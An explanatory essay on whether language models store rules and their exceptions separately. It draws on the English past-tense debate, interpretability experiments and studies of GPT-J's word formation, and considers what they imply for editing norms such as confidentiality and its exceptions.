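# How Language Models Store Rules and Their Exceptions, and What That Means for Editing Values

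## What is a rule with exceptions, and what would it mean to store them separately?

A rule with exceptions is a regularity that holds in most cases and fails in a few. The standard example is the English past tense. Most verbs form it by adding -ed, as in "walk, walked", and speakers extend the pattern to new verbs ("spammed"). About two hundred verbs are exceptions, including "go", whose past tense is "went". Norms, or rules about conduct, often have exceptions too. Most people think they should keep secret what others tell them in confidence, but most also accept exceptions when the person who confided agrees to disclosure, when somebody's life is in danger, or when a court orders it.

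Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn both sorts of regularity from text, along with many of the exceptions. A "rule" here is a regularity that a model extends to new cases, whether or not the model contains a statement of the rule. An exception is a case that fits the rule's description but calls for a different output. Researchers want to know whether a model stores the two separately, partly because developers change models after training. A developer who makes a model stricter or looser about keeping secrets needs to know how the change will affect the exceptions for consent, courts and danger.

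Professional codes spell out the confidentiality norm and its exceptions. Under the Missouri Supreme Court's *Supreme Court Rules* (1985), a lawyer may not reveal information about a client's case without the client's informed consent, but may do so to prevent reasonably certain death or serious injury, or to obey a court order. A lawyer suing for an unpaid fee may also reveal information to prove what work the fee was for. British doctors have a similar duty, which the General Medical Council's *Disclosing patients' personal information* calls "not absolute".

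AI developers also write norms as rules with exceptions. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, allows a business that deploys Claude to restrict the subjects Claude will discuss. But when a life is at risk, Claude should by default give basic safety information or point to the emergency services, whatever the business has instructed. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes hard rules, which neither developers nor users can override, from defaults, which they can.

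### The parts of a language model

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes the probability of each possible next word or piece of a word. It does this using a very large set of numbers called weights. Training sets these weights, and they stay fixed while the model runs.

The model processes text through a stack of layers. At every position in the text it keeps a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and each layer adds something to it. These values are called activations, and unlike the weights, they change with every input. Each layer has two parts, attention and an MLP ("multilayer perceptron"). Attention moves information between positions, so the vector at the end of "the past tense of go is" can include information about which verb came before. It consists of several units, called heads, that work in parallel. The MLP works on each position separately. It contains many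 small units, called neurons, each of which becomes active for certain patterns in the vector and adds something to the vector in response.

A vector is also a point in a space with many dimensions, and a direction in that space can carry information, such as whether a verb is in the past tense. Researchers look for such information with a probe, a small classifier they train to recover it from the activations at one layer.

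Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, which may change any of its weights. Knowledge editing aims to change one specific fact, rule or behaviour. Unlearning aims to remove specific knowledge or behaviour altogether. These methods mostly work by changing weights, and because each weight affects many outputs, a change aimed at one case can disturb others.

### Arbitrary, clustered and reasoned exceptions

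"Went" is an arbitrary exception. Nothing in the sound or meaning of "go" predicts it, so a learner has to store it and cannot reconstruct it after losing it.

Some irregular verbs form clusters with a pattern of their own, such as "sing, sang" and "ring, rang", or "sleep, slept" and "keep, kept". *Induction of First-Order Decision Lists*, by Mooney and Califf, describes a program that learns past tenses from examples. It produces an ordered list of instructions, and the first one that fits a verb determines its past tense. In a simple version, the first instruction changes -eep to -ept, the second changes a final -y to -ied, the third adds -d to verbs ending in -e, and the last adds -ed to everything else. Verbs that fit no pattern the program could find, such as "arise, arose", went to the top of the list as single entries. With 500 training verbs, there were 38 of these on average. The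 program also had to handle exceptions to exceptions, such as "bay", which ends in -y but becomes "bayed". An instruction in the middle of such a list can count as a rule or an exception, depending on which of its neighbours it is compared with.

The danger exception to the confidence norm is reasoned, meaning that it follows from a further principle, so someone who knows the principle can apply it to a case they haven't memorised. The Missouri Supreme Court bases the exception on the "overriding value of life and physical integrity" and gives the example of a client who has accidentally released toxic waste into a town's water supply. The lawyer may tell the authorities if people who drink the water run a substantial risk of serious disease.

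An exception made for a reason can widen when people think that reason through. The American Bar Association's model rule once let lawyers break a client's confidence to prevent a death only if the death was imminent. FindLaw's *Debate Over an ABA Legal Ethics Rule Underscores Lawyers’ Competing Obligations* describes how a revision dropped that requirement, so that a lawyer could act to prevent a slow poisoning as well as a sudden one. Critics feared that the change would weaken the trust between lawyer and client, which is the reason for keeping confidences.

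A reasoned exception is itself a narrower rule. "Disclose what is necessary to save a life" applies to unseen cases just as "keep confidences" does. The other exceptions to keeping confidences have different reasons behind them. Consent matters because the duty exists largely for the sake of the person who confided, while a court order relies on an authority outside the relationship. A change to a model could plausibly damage one of these exceptions and leave the others intact.

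No one can be sure of having listed all of a rule's exceptions. Holton, in *The Exception Proves the Rule*, finds in the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart the view that a rule can bind people even though its exceptions cannot be completely stated, and he defends that view as coherent. On this view, an exception does not refute the rule, as a counterexample would. A checklist of known exceptions used to test an edited model, however long, is therefore only a sample of the cases that should survive the edit.

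A legitimate exception is a departure from a rule that the model ought to keep. Other departures ought to be lost, such as a misprint or a wrong sum that the model may have memorised. Many experiments use planted errors as their exceptions because errors are easy to make and count, but these errors are nearly always arbitrary.

### Three accounts of storage

On the simplest account, a model stores a rule and its exceptions separately, and applies the rule only if it finds no stored exception. Mooney and Califf's list works this way. The program still produces "arose" if we delete the list's last instruction. If we delete the entry for "arise" instead, it applies the instruction for verbs ending in -e and produces "arised", the kind of mistake psychologists call over-regularisation.

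A second possibility is a single graded system in which all verbs share the same weights. Regular and irregular verbs would differ only in how many similar verbs support them. Learning "walked" would help somewhat with "kept", since both end in a t sound, and less with "went". Cognitive scientists have argued over these two accounts since the 1980s, in what they call the past-tense debate.

The remaining account is a shared rule with corrections. In this account, the model computes the rule's output for every case, including the exceptions, and a correction then changes the result for the exceptions.

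In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) tested this last account against the idea of separate stores. They trained small language models to add four-digit numbers and gave one training sum in twenty a random wrong answer, which the model could reproduce only by memorising it. For instance, they gave 3012 + 2473 the answer 7143 instead of 5485. If the model switched to a separate store for such sums, the correct answer should leave no trace in its activations. They looked for a trace by reading each layer's vector as though it were the final layer's. Just before the last layer, this gave the correct first digit for about half of the memorised sums and the memorised digit for about a tenth. At the last layer, it gave the memorised digit almost every time.

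They also trained models on questions about invented people, such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", again with some wrong answers. Erasing the mentor's identity from the activations substantially impaired recall of the memorised answers, even though a model that has memorised an answer does not need to work out who the mentor is. The effect was smaller than on ordinary questions. Following the rule did not depend on memorisation in the same way. In the addition model, restoring neuron activations from before the errors were learned removed most of the memorised answers but left accuracy on new sums at 100 per cent.

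This is good evidence for corrections on top of a rule, but it is limited. The models were tiny, the exceptions were random errors, and none of the evidence concerns norms. The memorised answers also depended on many scattered signals at once, which fits a graded system fairly well too.

The accounts come apart when somebody intervenes on the model:

| Account | Delete the rule | Reverse the rule | Delete the exceptions |
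|---|---|---|---|
| Separate stores | Exceptions survive | Exceptions stay as they were | Rule survives; "went" turns into "goed" |
| One graded system | Exceptions weaken, especially those most like regular cases | Exceptions drift towards the new rule | Rule weakens for regular cases that resemble the exceptions |
| Shared rule with corrections | Exceptions fail where the corrections depend on the rule's steps | Exceptions may move with the rule, or even reverse | Rule survives; "went" turns into "goed" |

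Deleting the exceptions cannot show whether a model stores them separately from the rule or as corrections to a shared rule, because the rule should survive in either case. Only interventions on the rule can distinguish the two.

Reversing a rule can give an ambiguous result, as a toy calculation shows. Suppose a model discloses a secret when a score is above zero, and the norm of keeping confidences contributes −1. A correction for danger to life might add 2 to the score or multiply it by −1. Either way, the score becomes +1 and the model discloses. Now reverse the norm so that it contributes +1. If the correction adds 2, the score is 3 and the model still discloses when a life is in danger. If the correction multiplies by −1, the score is −1 and the model withholds secrets only when a life is in danger. The model would also disclose in that situation if the rule and exception were stored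 separately, so an experimenter would learn much only if it withheld the secret. Verbs make a cleaner test because they have more than two possible outputs.

The accounts can also overlap. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) analyses a learner that has to master a rule and arbitrary exceptions together. Its example from language is "jumped" and "went". In the model, each case is a random vector labelled plus or minus one. A hidden rule sets most of the labels, the rest are set at random, and the learner cannot tell which are which. A linear classifier cannot both learn the rule well and memorize the random labels. A more flexible learner, which judges a case by its similarity to all the training cases, can fit the random labels almost perfectly and still apply the rule well to new cases.

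The reason is how it measures similarity. The simplest measure is aρ + bρ², where a and b are fixed positive numbers and ρ is the overlap between two cases, which is about 1 for a case compared with itself and close to 0 for unrelated cases. A new case overlaps only slightly with each training case, so the squared term is nearly zero, but the small contributions of the first term add up across thousands of cases to give the rule. When a training case appears again, its overlap with itself is about 1, and the squared term adds a contribution that can override the rule. A single round of training therefore produces one predictor with a component that carries the rule and another that can hold exceptions. The mathematics covers only random vectors and arbitrary exceptions. Reasoned exceptions, which extend to new cases, would need something more.

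### Separate outputs, representations and weights

"Separate" can mean that a model gives different outputs for the two kinds of case, such as "walked" for a regular verb and "went" for an irregular one. This sense is the easiest to check, but it has no bearing on editing because all three accounts of storage predict the same outputs until someone intervenes on the model. OpenAI acknowledges a related difficulty with norms, which is that a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave unexpectedly in new situations.

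Storing a rule and its exceptions separately can also mean representing them differently inside the model, so that their activations lie in different directions and a probe can tell them apart. This matters for editing because an editor needs a specific target. A method that suppresses the rule's direction can preserve the exceptions only if they do not rely on that direction.

In the strictest sense, a rule and its exceptions are stored separately if they depend on different weights. *Understanding or Memorizing?* (2026) studies this kind of separation using the German words for "the", which vary with a noun's gender and its role in the sentence. It examines which weights would have to change for a model to prefer another article in a given context, then measures how much the weights for different swaps overlap. Where they overlap heavily, an edit meant for one article is likely to affect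 another.

A rule and its exception can use the same neurons but activate them differently. In the addition model, Du and colleagues found a neuron that was strongly active for sums between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000. After the model had memorised a wrong answer to 3536 + 4028, whose true sum falls in the upper range, the neuron's activation on that problem fell from 2.07 to 0.18, while its general pattern stayed much the same. The exception still shared this neuron with the rule, so removing the neuron would have damaged the rule as well.

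For norms, we have at least a developer's impression that much of the storage is shared. Askell and Carlsmith write that training Claude in even quite narrow behaviour often has broad effects on its understanding of who it is. They worry that teaching it to always recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this does not serve the person, could make it care more about covering itself than about the person's needs. Such spillover is to be expected if norms share weights, but it is an observation about behaviour rather than a measurement of the weights.

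## What did the past-tense debate establish about rules and exceptions?

The argument over whether rules and exceptions are stored separately began with a mistake that children make. Many young children say "went" correctly, then start to say "goed" as well, and eventually settle on "went". Parents almost never make such errors, as Marcus points out in *Why do children say “breaked”?* (1996), so children can't simply be copying them. The usual explanation was that children memorise "went" first, then discover the rule of adding -ed and apply it too widely. In 1986 two psychologists built a network that made the same mistakes without containing a rule, which started a dispute that has lasted for decades. The dispute concerns only words, and the evidence comes from children, brain-damaged patients and small networks trained only on verbs.

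### A network with no rule in it

In *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, Rumelhart and McClelland (1986) wanted to show that a system could behave as if it followed a rule without containing a statement of the rule. They compared such a system to a honeycomb, whose regular shape comes from balls of wax pressing against one another.

Their network turned the sound of a verb's stem into the sound of its past tense. It had a fixed number of units but had to accept words of any length, so they broke each word into overlapping groups of three sounds. Representing every possible group separately would have required 42,875 units, so they described the groups by phonetic features instead. One unit, for example, turned on for any vowel between two consonants that interrupt the flow of air, as in "came". With 460 such units they could code all their verbs, and verbs that sounded alike turned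 on many of the same units.

Another 460 units coded the past tense. Every input unit had a weighted connection to every output unit, which makes 211,600 connections, and nothing lay between the two layers. Given a verb, each output unit added up the weights from the input units that were on. It then came on with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(net − θ)/T)),

where net is that sum, θ is the unit's threshold and T is a constant that sets how random the unit is. The learning procedure compared the result with the correct past tense. If a unit was off and should have been on, the procedure raised the weights from all the active inputs by 1 and lowered the threshold by 1. If the unit was on and should have been off, it did the opposite.

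Rumelhart and McClelland trained the network in two stages. They first showed it ten very common verbs, ten times each. Eight of these were irregular, including "go", "come" and "take". They then added 410 less common verbs, 334 of them regular, and ran through all 420 another 190 times. They meant the first stage to represent a small child's vocabulary and the second to represent the rapid growth that follows.

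In the first stage the network did equally well on regular and irregular verbs. When the new verbs were added, its performance on the common irregular ones fell. From about the 11th pass to the 30th, forms such as "goed" and "wented" together scored higher than the correct ones. The correct forms' scores then gradually recovered, and by the end the network made almost no errors on the 420 verbs.

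A miniature version of the network, with eight input units and eight output units, helps show why this happens. Each input switches on one unit from 1 to 3, one from 4 to 6, and either 7 or 8. The rule is to copy the first two and swap 7 and 8, so 2-4-7 becomes 2-4-8. Of the 18 possible inputs, only 1-4-7 is an exception, and it stays as it is. Rumelhart and McClelland first trained this network on the exception and one regular case, until it got each output unit right close to 90 per cent of the time. Then they trained it on all 18 inputs. After ten rounds it was turning 1-4-7 into 1-4-8, because 17 of the 18 cases were pushing the weights towards the swap.

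Once the network made few errors on regular cases, the exception accounted for more of the remaining corrections. These corrections strengthened the connections from units 1 and 4 to output unit 7. Other weights also had to shift so that similar inputs, such as 1-5-7 and 2-4-7, would still follow the rule. After 500 rounds, the network got nearly everything right.

Irregular verbs therefore have no entries of their own in the network. Rumelhart and McClelland write that the weights of the full network do not represent them "in any separable way". The network also has no step that classifies a verb as regular or irregular, since every verb goes through the same connections.

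They also tested the full network on 86 rarer verbs it had not been trained on. It got more than 90 per cent of the sound features right. It gave most of the irregular verbs regular endings, as in "digged" and "catched", but "wept" and "clung" also appeared among its candidates. It never gave a regular verb the wrong variant of the ending, such as a d sound instead of the t sound in "sipped".

### Pinker and Prince's objections

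Pinker and Prince (1988), in *On Language and Connectionism*, thought these results were poor. The network made errors on 24 of the 72 unseen regular verbs. For six, including "jump" and "soak", no candidate was strong enough to count as an answer. For the other 18 it produced a wrong form, though for 12 of them the right form was also among the candidates. Some of the wrong forms were bizarre, such as "membled" for "mailed" and "toureder" for "toured". Adults do not make errors like these, and they can always produce a past tense for "soak".

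Pinker and Prince attributed the network's failures to its lack of a variable, a symbol that can stand for any verb stem. A speaker who knows the rule can add -ed to any stem because the rule applies however the stem sounds. The network could only associate particular sounds with other sounds, so it might not produce a past tense for a verb that sounded too different from the ones it had learned.

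The network also could not give different past tenses to verbs that sound the same, such as "write, wrote" and "right, righted". English speakers treat verbs made from nouns as regular, even when they sound like irregular ones. A hockey player who hits somebody with a high stick has "high-sticked" them, not "high-stuck" them. The exception "stuck" belongs to a particular verb, and a system whose only input is sound cannot determine where it applies.

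The network coded each word as a set of three-sound groups, which caused further trouble. The Australian language Oykangand has the words "algal" (straight) and "algalgal" (ramrod straight), which contain the same groups, so the network could not distinguish them. It could also learn patterns that no human language has, such as reversing every word.

The most damaging objection was to the training schedule. Regular verbs made up 20 per cent of the first ten verbs and 80 per cent of the 420, and the over-regularised errors began exactly when the mixture changed. Pinker and Prince looked for a similar change in children by counting the verbs in transcripts of their speech. They found that about half of the verbs were regular at every stage, with no consistent rise before the errors began. While one child, Eve, was over-regularising, 43 per cent of the different verbs her parents used were regular,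 but irregular verbs occurred three times as often as regular ones.

Pinker and Prince also based an argument on plural nouns. Irregular plurals are rare even among the most common nouns, so children never go through a stage when most of the plurals they know are irregular. Yet a boy named Adam said "feet" nine times in the recordings, starting at age two, before he first said "foots" at three years and nine months. Pinker and Prince suggested that children must work out that "go" and "went" are forms of the same verb before they can learn any pattern that links present and past.

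These objections undermined the network as a model of children, but they did less to show that children have a rule. Pinker and Prince sketched a simple rule learner that makes the same over-regularisation errors. Each candidate rule has a strength equal to the number of verbs that have followed it, and the learner chooses a past tense by multiplying each rule's strength by how well the verb fits it. In their example, the pattern behind "spoke" has a strength of 1 and a fit of 0.75, so it scores 0.75. The regular rule fits "speak" less well, at 0.2. With a strength of 2 it scores 0.4 and loses, but with a strength of 4 it scores 0.8, and the learner starts to say "speaked". Since these errors can come from competing rules as well as from a network, we cannot use them to tell which a child has.

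### Words and rules

Pinker argues in *Words and Rules* that language depends on two distinct mechanisms, an associative memory and rules that manipulate symbols. People store irregular past tenses in memory and can form regular ones by adding -ed to the stem. Finding a past tense in memory blocks the rule, so people say "went" instead of "goed". If they find nothing, they apply the rule by default, which lets them form the past tense of new verbs. It also explains why children make errors, because a child with a weak memory of "went" will sometimes fail to retrieve it and say "goed".

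Pinker's theory resembles Mooney and Califf's ordered list, but the memory it describes is more loosely organized. Words that sound alike reinforce one another in memory, which helps explain why so many irregular verbs come in clusters and why people sometimes extend a cluster to a new verb. Irregular past tenses also need frequent use to survive. The ten most common English verbs are all irregular, and irregular verbs that become rare tend to turn regular.

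Both sides therefore accepted that people handle irregular verbs through graded associations. They disagreed about regular verbs, which Rumelhart and McClelland explained by the same associations and Pinker explained by a rule.

Children's error rates seemed to favour Pinker. *Overregularization in Language Acquisition* (Marcus, Pinker and colleagues, 1992) analysed 11,521 irregular past tenses from the speech of 83 children. The median error rate was only 2.5 per cent and stayed roughly constant from age two into the school years. Errors affected most irregular verbs. Occasional failures of memory would produce this pattern. In the 1986 network, by contrast, the regularised forms were stronger than the correct ones for a time.

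In *More overregularizations after all* (2000), Maratsos replied that a low overall error rate can hide long periods of error. He found such periods in three children whose speech had been recorded over several years. The overall rate depends mostly on the few verbs children say most often, and a child may have mastered those while still getting many others wrong. Even a low, steady rate would not have settled the debate, because a single network that has nearly finished learning would also make occasional errors, mostly on exceptions that were rare in its training.

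Pinker and Prince also cited a study by Kuczaj, who found that age best predicted children's mastery of irregular past tenses, while the average length of their utterances, a common measure of grammatical development, best predicted their mastery of regular ones. This fits the view that children memorize irregular forms from hearing them and acquire the regular rule as the rest of their grammar develops. A single network might show a similar pattern, though, because it needs repeated exposure to learn an arbitrary form but can learn a regular one from other verbs.

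### Patients who lose one kind of verb

Studies of patients with brain damage came closer to an experimental test of whether rules and exceptions depend on different systems. If they do, some patients should lose the exceptions and keep the rule, and others the reverse. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation, and *A Neural Dissociation within Language* (Ullman, Corkin and colleagues, 1997) reported one. Patients with Alzheimer's disease, which impairs memory for words, had more trouble with irregular verbs. Patients with Parkinson's disease, which affects brain circuits involved in skilled routines, had more trouble with regular and made-up verbs.

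*Impairments in Verb Morphology after Brain Injury* (Joanisse and Seidenberg, 1999) showed that a single network could produce a similar pattern. The network formed the past tense using separate units for a verb's sound and its meaning. Damage to the meaning units mainly affected irregular verbs, and damage to the sound units mainly affected made-up verbs. A made-up verb has no meaning, so the network must work from its sound alone. The sound of "go" doesn't help the network produce "went", so it has to use the meaning units to identify the verb.

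We can see how this happens in Rumelhart and McClelland's eight-unit network. Output unit 7 comes on when its inputs add up to more than zero. We can invent weights for it of 30 each from units 1 and 4, −50 from unit 7, 50 from unit 8, and 0 from the others. With these weights, the unit gives the correct output for all 17 regular cases and for the exception. We can then damage the network either by reducing the weights from units 1 and 4 to 20 or by halving the weights from units 7 and 8.

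| Input | Unit 7 should be | Undamaged | Units 1 and 4 weakened | Units 7 and 8 weakened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-4-7 (exception) | on | 10 | −10, wrong | 35 |
| 1-5-7 (regular) | off | −20 | −30 | 5, wrong |
| 2-5-7 (regular) | off | −50 | −50 | −25 |
| 2-5-8 (regular) | on | 50 | 50 | 25 |

Weakening units 1 and 4 makes the network over-regularise the exception but leaves every regular case correct. Weakening units 7 and 8 leaves the exception correct but causes errors in four regular cases, all of which share two units with the exception. This is a double dissociation in a single layer of weights, with no separate store for exceptions. The weights that produce the exception are also used in regular cases.

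A double dissociation shows that regular cases and exceptions do not depend equally on every part of the system. But the two may still share parts, with exceptions needing some of them more than regular cases do. The same caution applies to experiments that prune parts of an artificial network to see which cases fail.

Pinker and Ullman debated the evidence with McClelland and Patterson in a pair of 2002 articles. In *The Past and Future of the Past Tense*, Pinker and Ullman argued that Joanisse and Seidenberg's network actually had two mechanisms. Its meaning layer had one unit per verb and no information about what the verbs meant. They considered this layer a mental dictionary in effect, so damage to it naturally affected the words that speakers have to look up. This is a serious objection, because a unit that represents only "go" is a natural place to attach "went". But the network's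 regular verbs also used these units, and it had no component that applied a rule.

McClelland and Patterson pointed out in *Rules or Connections in Past-Tense Inflections* that most exceptions are partly regular. "Kept", "told" and "said" change the vowel but still end in a t or d sound, as regular past tenses do. A single network that handles both regular verbs and exceptions can use this resemblance to produce the exceptions, whereas the resemblance wouldn't help if exceptions were stored separately.

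The results from 1986 partly support this point. Preschool children regularised verbs such as "feel, felt" and "catch, caught" less often than any other group of vowel-changing verbs, and they made the most errors on verbs such as "blow, blew". Rumelhart and McClelland found broadly the same order in their network. A defender of separate stores could answer that the resemblance is left over from the history of English, or that a familiar ending helps children recognise a past tense. The network showed the same advantage, although it did not have to recognise past tenses because its training always supplied the correct one.

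By this time the theories had moved closer together. Pinker and Ullman allowed that people may store regular past tenses as well, especially common ones, but do not have to. That makes their theory more plausible but harder to test, since a regular past tense may now come from either mechanism. Seidenberg and Plaut (2012), who favour the single mechanism, looked back after 25 years and thought it was unclear who had "won".

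### Many graded rules

Albright and Hayes (2003) proposed a third account in *Rules vs. Analogy in English Past Tenses*. They agreed with Pinker that speakers have explicit rules, but argued that speakers have a great many of them, of differing strength, for both regular and irregular verbs.

Their computer model forms rules by minimal generalisation. It compares two verbs that undergo the same change and keeps only what they have in common. Pinker and Prince's rule learner worked in much the same way. In their example, the learner gets a rule from "tip, tipped" that adds a t sound after p, and one from "walk, walked" that adds it after k. These combine into a rule for consonants that, like p and k, briefly stop the air and do not use the voice. "Pace, paced" then widens the rule to all voiceless consonants.

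Albright and Hayes's model keeps the narrow rules as well as the broad ones. Corkery, Matusevych and Goldwater (2019) explain in *Are we there yet?* that it chooses between them by comparing their confidence scores. A rule's score depends on how often the rule is right and on how many verbs it could apply to. For the made-up verb "gleed", one rule gives "gleeded", on the pattern of "need, needed", and another gives "gled", on the pattern of "read" and "breed".

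As a result, the regular past tense is more certain for some verbs than for others. English verbs that end in an f, s or sh sound are all regular, so a narrow rule for these verbs scores very high. Albright and Hayes call such a group of verbs an island of reliability, and irregular patterns can have islands too. They tested this by asking people to produce and rate past tenses for made-up verbs, some inside the islands and some outside. People favored a past tense more when the verb fell inside an island for that pattern, whether the pattern was regular or irregular.

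This is hard to explain under words-and-rules theory, in which the regular rule applies regardless of how the stem sounds. Pinker and Ullman could reply that people also remember regular verbs, and that memories of "missed" and "kissed" make a similar new form sound better. But then memory explains part of what the theory attributes to the rule. The finding does not support the 1986 network either, since the model that predicted it consists only of explicit rules. Researchers have since used adjective endings to test whether GPT-J, a large language model, relies on rules or on similarity to stored words.

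Kirov and Cotterell (2018), in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, trained the model on several thousand verbs. It was right on every unseen regular verb, but its first choice was never an irregular form, even for irregular verbs it had been trained on. So although graded rules can describe patterns very well, this model would still need some kind of memory to produce "went".

### Modern networks on the same verbs

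Kirov and Cotterell wanted to know how many of Pinker and Prince's objections still held for newer networks. They trained a recurrent network, which reads a verb one sound at a time and then produces its past tense the same way. This keeps the sounds in order, so the network can tell "algal" from "algalgal". They used 4,039 verbs, 168 of them irregular, and held back a tenth for the final test.

The network got 99.8 per cent of its training verbs right, including 97.6 per cent of the irregular ones. On unseen verbs it scored 98.9 per cent for regular verbs and 28.6 per cent for irregular ones. The low irregular score is reasonable, since many irregular past tenses are arbitrary. All its errors on unseen irregular verbs were over-regularised forms such as "throwed". It got five of these verbs right, and each resembled a verb it had learned. Three were prefixed forms such as "retold", and another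 was "slung", which is like "clung". Its few errors on regular verbs involved vowels, such as "thun" for "thinned".

Kirov and Cotterell kept the training set the same throughout, so they avoided the objection about a sudden change in vocabulary. They did not see the general decline and recovery that Rumelhart and McClelland had produced, but individual verbs did go back and forth. The past tense of "fly", for example, alternated between "flied" and "flew", with other errors in between, until about the 70th pass through the training data.

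These results refute the claim that a network cannot learn the past tense without a built-in rule, but they do not show how this network stores the exceptions. Kirov and Cotterell say they cannot tell whether it uses one path or two, because its internal computations are opaque. A network designed without a separate memory could still develop one during training.

They also compared the network with people, using Albright and Hayes's made-up verbs. They measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 when a model and people rank the past tenses in the same order of likelihood and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. The network scored 0.48 for regular forms and 0.45 for irregular ones, compared with 0.35 and 0.36 for the model with graded rules.

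These scores came from a single trained network. Corkery and colleagues trained the same kind of network 20 times from different random starting weights. Every network learned the real verbs almost perfectly, but the correlation with people ranged from 0.15 to 0.56 for regular forms and from 0.23 to 0.41 for irregular ones. They then trained 50 networks and pooled the answers, treating each network as one participant. The correlation was 0.45 for regular forms but only 0.19 for irregular ones. On most of the measures they tried, Albright and Hayes's rules matched people better.

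The correlation was highest after only ten passes through the data, at 0.47 for regular forms and 0.50 for irregular ones, but at that point the networks got only 6.5 per cent of the real irregular verbs right. By the time they had memorised the exceptions, they matched people less well on new verbs. Adults know the exceptions and still treat new verbs sensibly, so the networks fall short as models of people. A finding about rules and exceptions from one training run of an artificial network also may not hold for the next, because two runs can agree on nearly every verb they have learned and still extend the patterns differently.

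Corkery and colleagues also examined the activations of one of the networks, which grouped verbs by their final sounds, so that "strip", "grip" and "trip" lay close together. Made-up verbs often took the same kind of past tense as their neighbours, but the network turned "stip" into "stup" even though the verbs around it were regular. This looks more like a graded system than two stores, but the activations do not show which weights produce the past tense.

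Ma and Gao (2022), in *How do we get there?*, repeated the test with transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots, though theirs were very small and learned only verbs. Across different versions of the training data, the transformers got at least 93 per cent of unseen regular verbs right and between 0 and 22 per cent of unseen irregular ones. How closely they matched people varied even more than it had for the recurrent networks. For regular forms, the correlation with how often people produced them ranged from −0.19 to 0.70.

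Ma and Gao were mainly interested in frequency, and distinguished the number of different verbs that follow a pattern from the number of times each verb appears. When they repeated irregular verbs as often as they occur in English and showed each regular verb once, accuracy on unseen irregular verbs rose from 2 to 22 per cent in their basic model, while accuracy on regular verbs hardly changed. When they cut the number of different regular verbs in each round of training to match the 129 irregular ones, accuracy on regular verbs fell from 97 to about 73 per cent. They concluded that the networks had some abstract representation of regular and irregular verbs as categories.

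The frequency results don't justify that conclusion, because a single graded system could produce them too. Every verb that takes -ed supports the other regular verbs, so the number of different verbs matters most. An irregular pattern has only a few members, so the network has to see them many times to learn it.

Another experiment further supports the idea of categories. Ma and Gao trained some of the networks to produce a label, "regular" or "irregular", before the past tense. About 90 per cent of errors on irregular verbs came from treating them as regular. When the researchers supplied the correct label, accuracy on unseen irregular verbs rose in one case from 10 to 54 per cent. These networks had evidently learned more irregular patterns than they normally used, and often failed only because they had put the verb in the wrong category. But they had learned the categories from the researchers'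 labels, and the same weights could still produce both kinds of past tense once they had a label.

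## Do language models form words by rule or by likeness to stored examples?

English commonly turns adjectives into nouns by adding -ity or -ness, as in "availability" and "selfishness". Someone who meets a new adjective could apply a rule, such as "add -ness to adjectives in -ish", or could recall similar adjectives and use the ending they take. Psychologists call these remembered cases exemplars. The two methods often give the same answer, but the difference matters for editing a model, because a rule might be a single target, unlike a large collection of remembered words. The evidence on this question comes from words and grammar, not norms.

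In *Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models*, Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025) tested whether rules or likeness to stored examples better describes how GPT-J forms words. GPT-J is an openly available language model from 2021 with about six billion weights. Because its training text, the Pile, is public, they could train a rule learner and an exemplar model on the same words GPT-J had seen, then compare all three on words that none of them had seen.

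### Two programs and 200 invented adjectives

The rule learner was Albright and Hayes's program, which forms many graded rules and applies the most reliable one that fits. The exemplar model stores every adjective in its training data with the noun made from it, and forms no rules. Given a new adjective, it measures how similar the word sounds to each stored adjective, adds up the similarities separately for -ity and -ness, and generally chooses the ending with the larger total. A few very similar words can outweigh many less similar ones.

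Hofmann and colleagues trained each program twice, once on types and once on tokens. A noun that occurs a thousand times in the Pile is one type but a thousand tokens, so common nouns get more weight when a program is trained on tokens. Training on types gives every noun the same weight.

They then generated 50 invented adjectives for each of four endings, including "tegornable", "friquish", "cormasive" and "momogorous". Neither the adjectives nor the nouns made from them occurred in the Pile. For each adjective, they computed GPT-J's probabilities for the -ity noun and the -ness noun, and counted the more probable one as its prediction. Because the wording of a prompt can affect the result, they averaged the scores over twelve prompts.

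The table shows how many different nouns of each kind are in the Pile, followed by the percentage of invented adjectives for which each program made the same choice as GPT-J.

| Ending | -ity nouns | -ness nouns | Rules, types | Rules, tokens | Exemplars, types | Exemplars, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| -able | 11,081 | 1,034 | 89.3 | 89.3 | 89.3 | 89.3 |
| -ish | 0 | 1,502 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
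| -ive | 4,508 | 2,438 | 65.8 | 66.2 | 62.2 | 68.8 |
| -ous | 1,372 | 2,450 | 65.7 | 61.3 | 61.0 | 70.3 |

Adjectives with regular endings do not distinguish the two methods. In the Pile, every noun formed from an -ish adjective ends in -ness, so the rule learner finds a rule for -ness and the exemplar model finds only neighbours with -ness. Both programs chose -ness for every invented -ish adjective and -ity for every -able one, so they necessarily got the same score. Adjectives in -ive and -ous can take either ending, and on these the programs agreed only 54 per cent of the time.

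For both variable endings, the exemplar model trained on tokens matched GPT-J most closely. Its lead over the other three programs was statistically significant for -ous, but for -ive its lead over the rule learner trained on tokens was not. Even the best program failed to predict about three in ten of GPT-J's choices, compared with half for random guessing. When both programs learned from types, the rule learner matched GPT-J better than the exemplar model did. The results therefore favour the exemplar model only when its examples are weighted by how often they occur.

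### How "pepulative" gets its noun

The programs form different nouns from the invented adjective "pepulative". The most reliable rule that applies is that adjectives in -tive take -ity, so both versions of the rule learner produce "pepulativity". The exemplar model trained on types does too, since adjectives in -lative have 88 nouns in -ity and only 27 in -ness. But some of the adjectives most similar to "pepulative" have very common -ness nouns. "Manipulativeness" occurs 1,544 times in the Pile and "manipulativity" only 26 times. The exemplar model trained on tokens produces "pepulativeness", and so does GPT-J.

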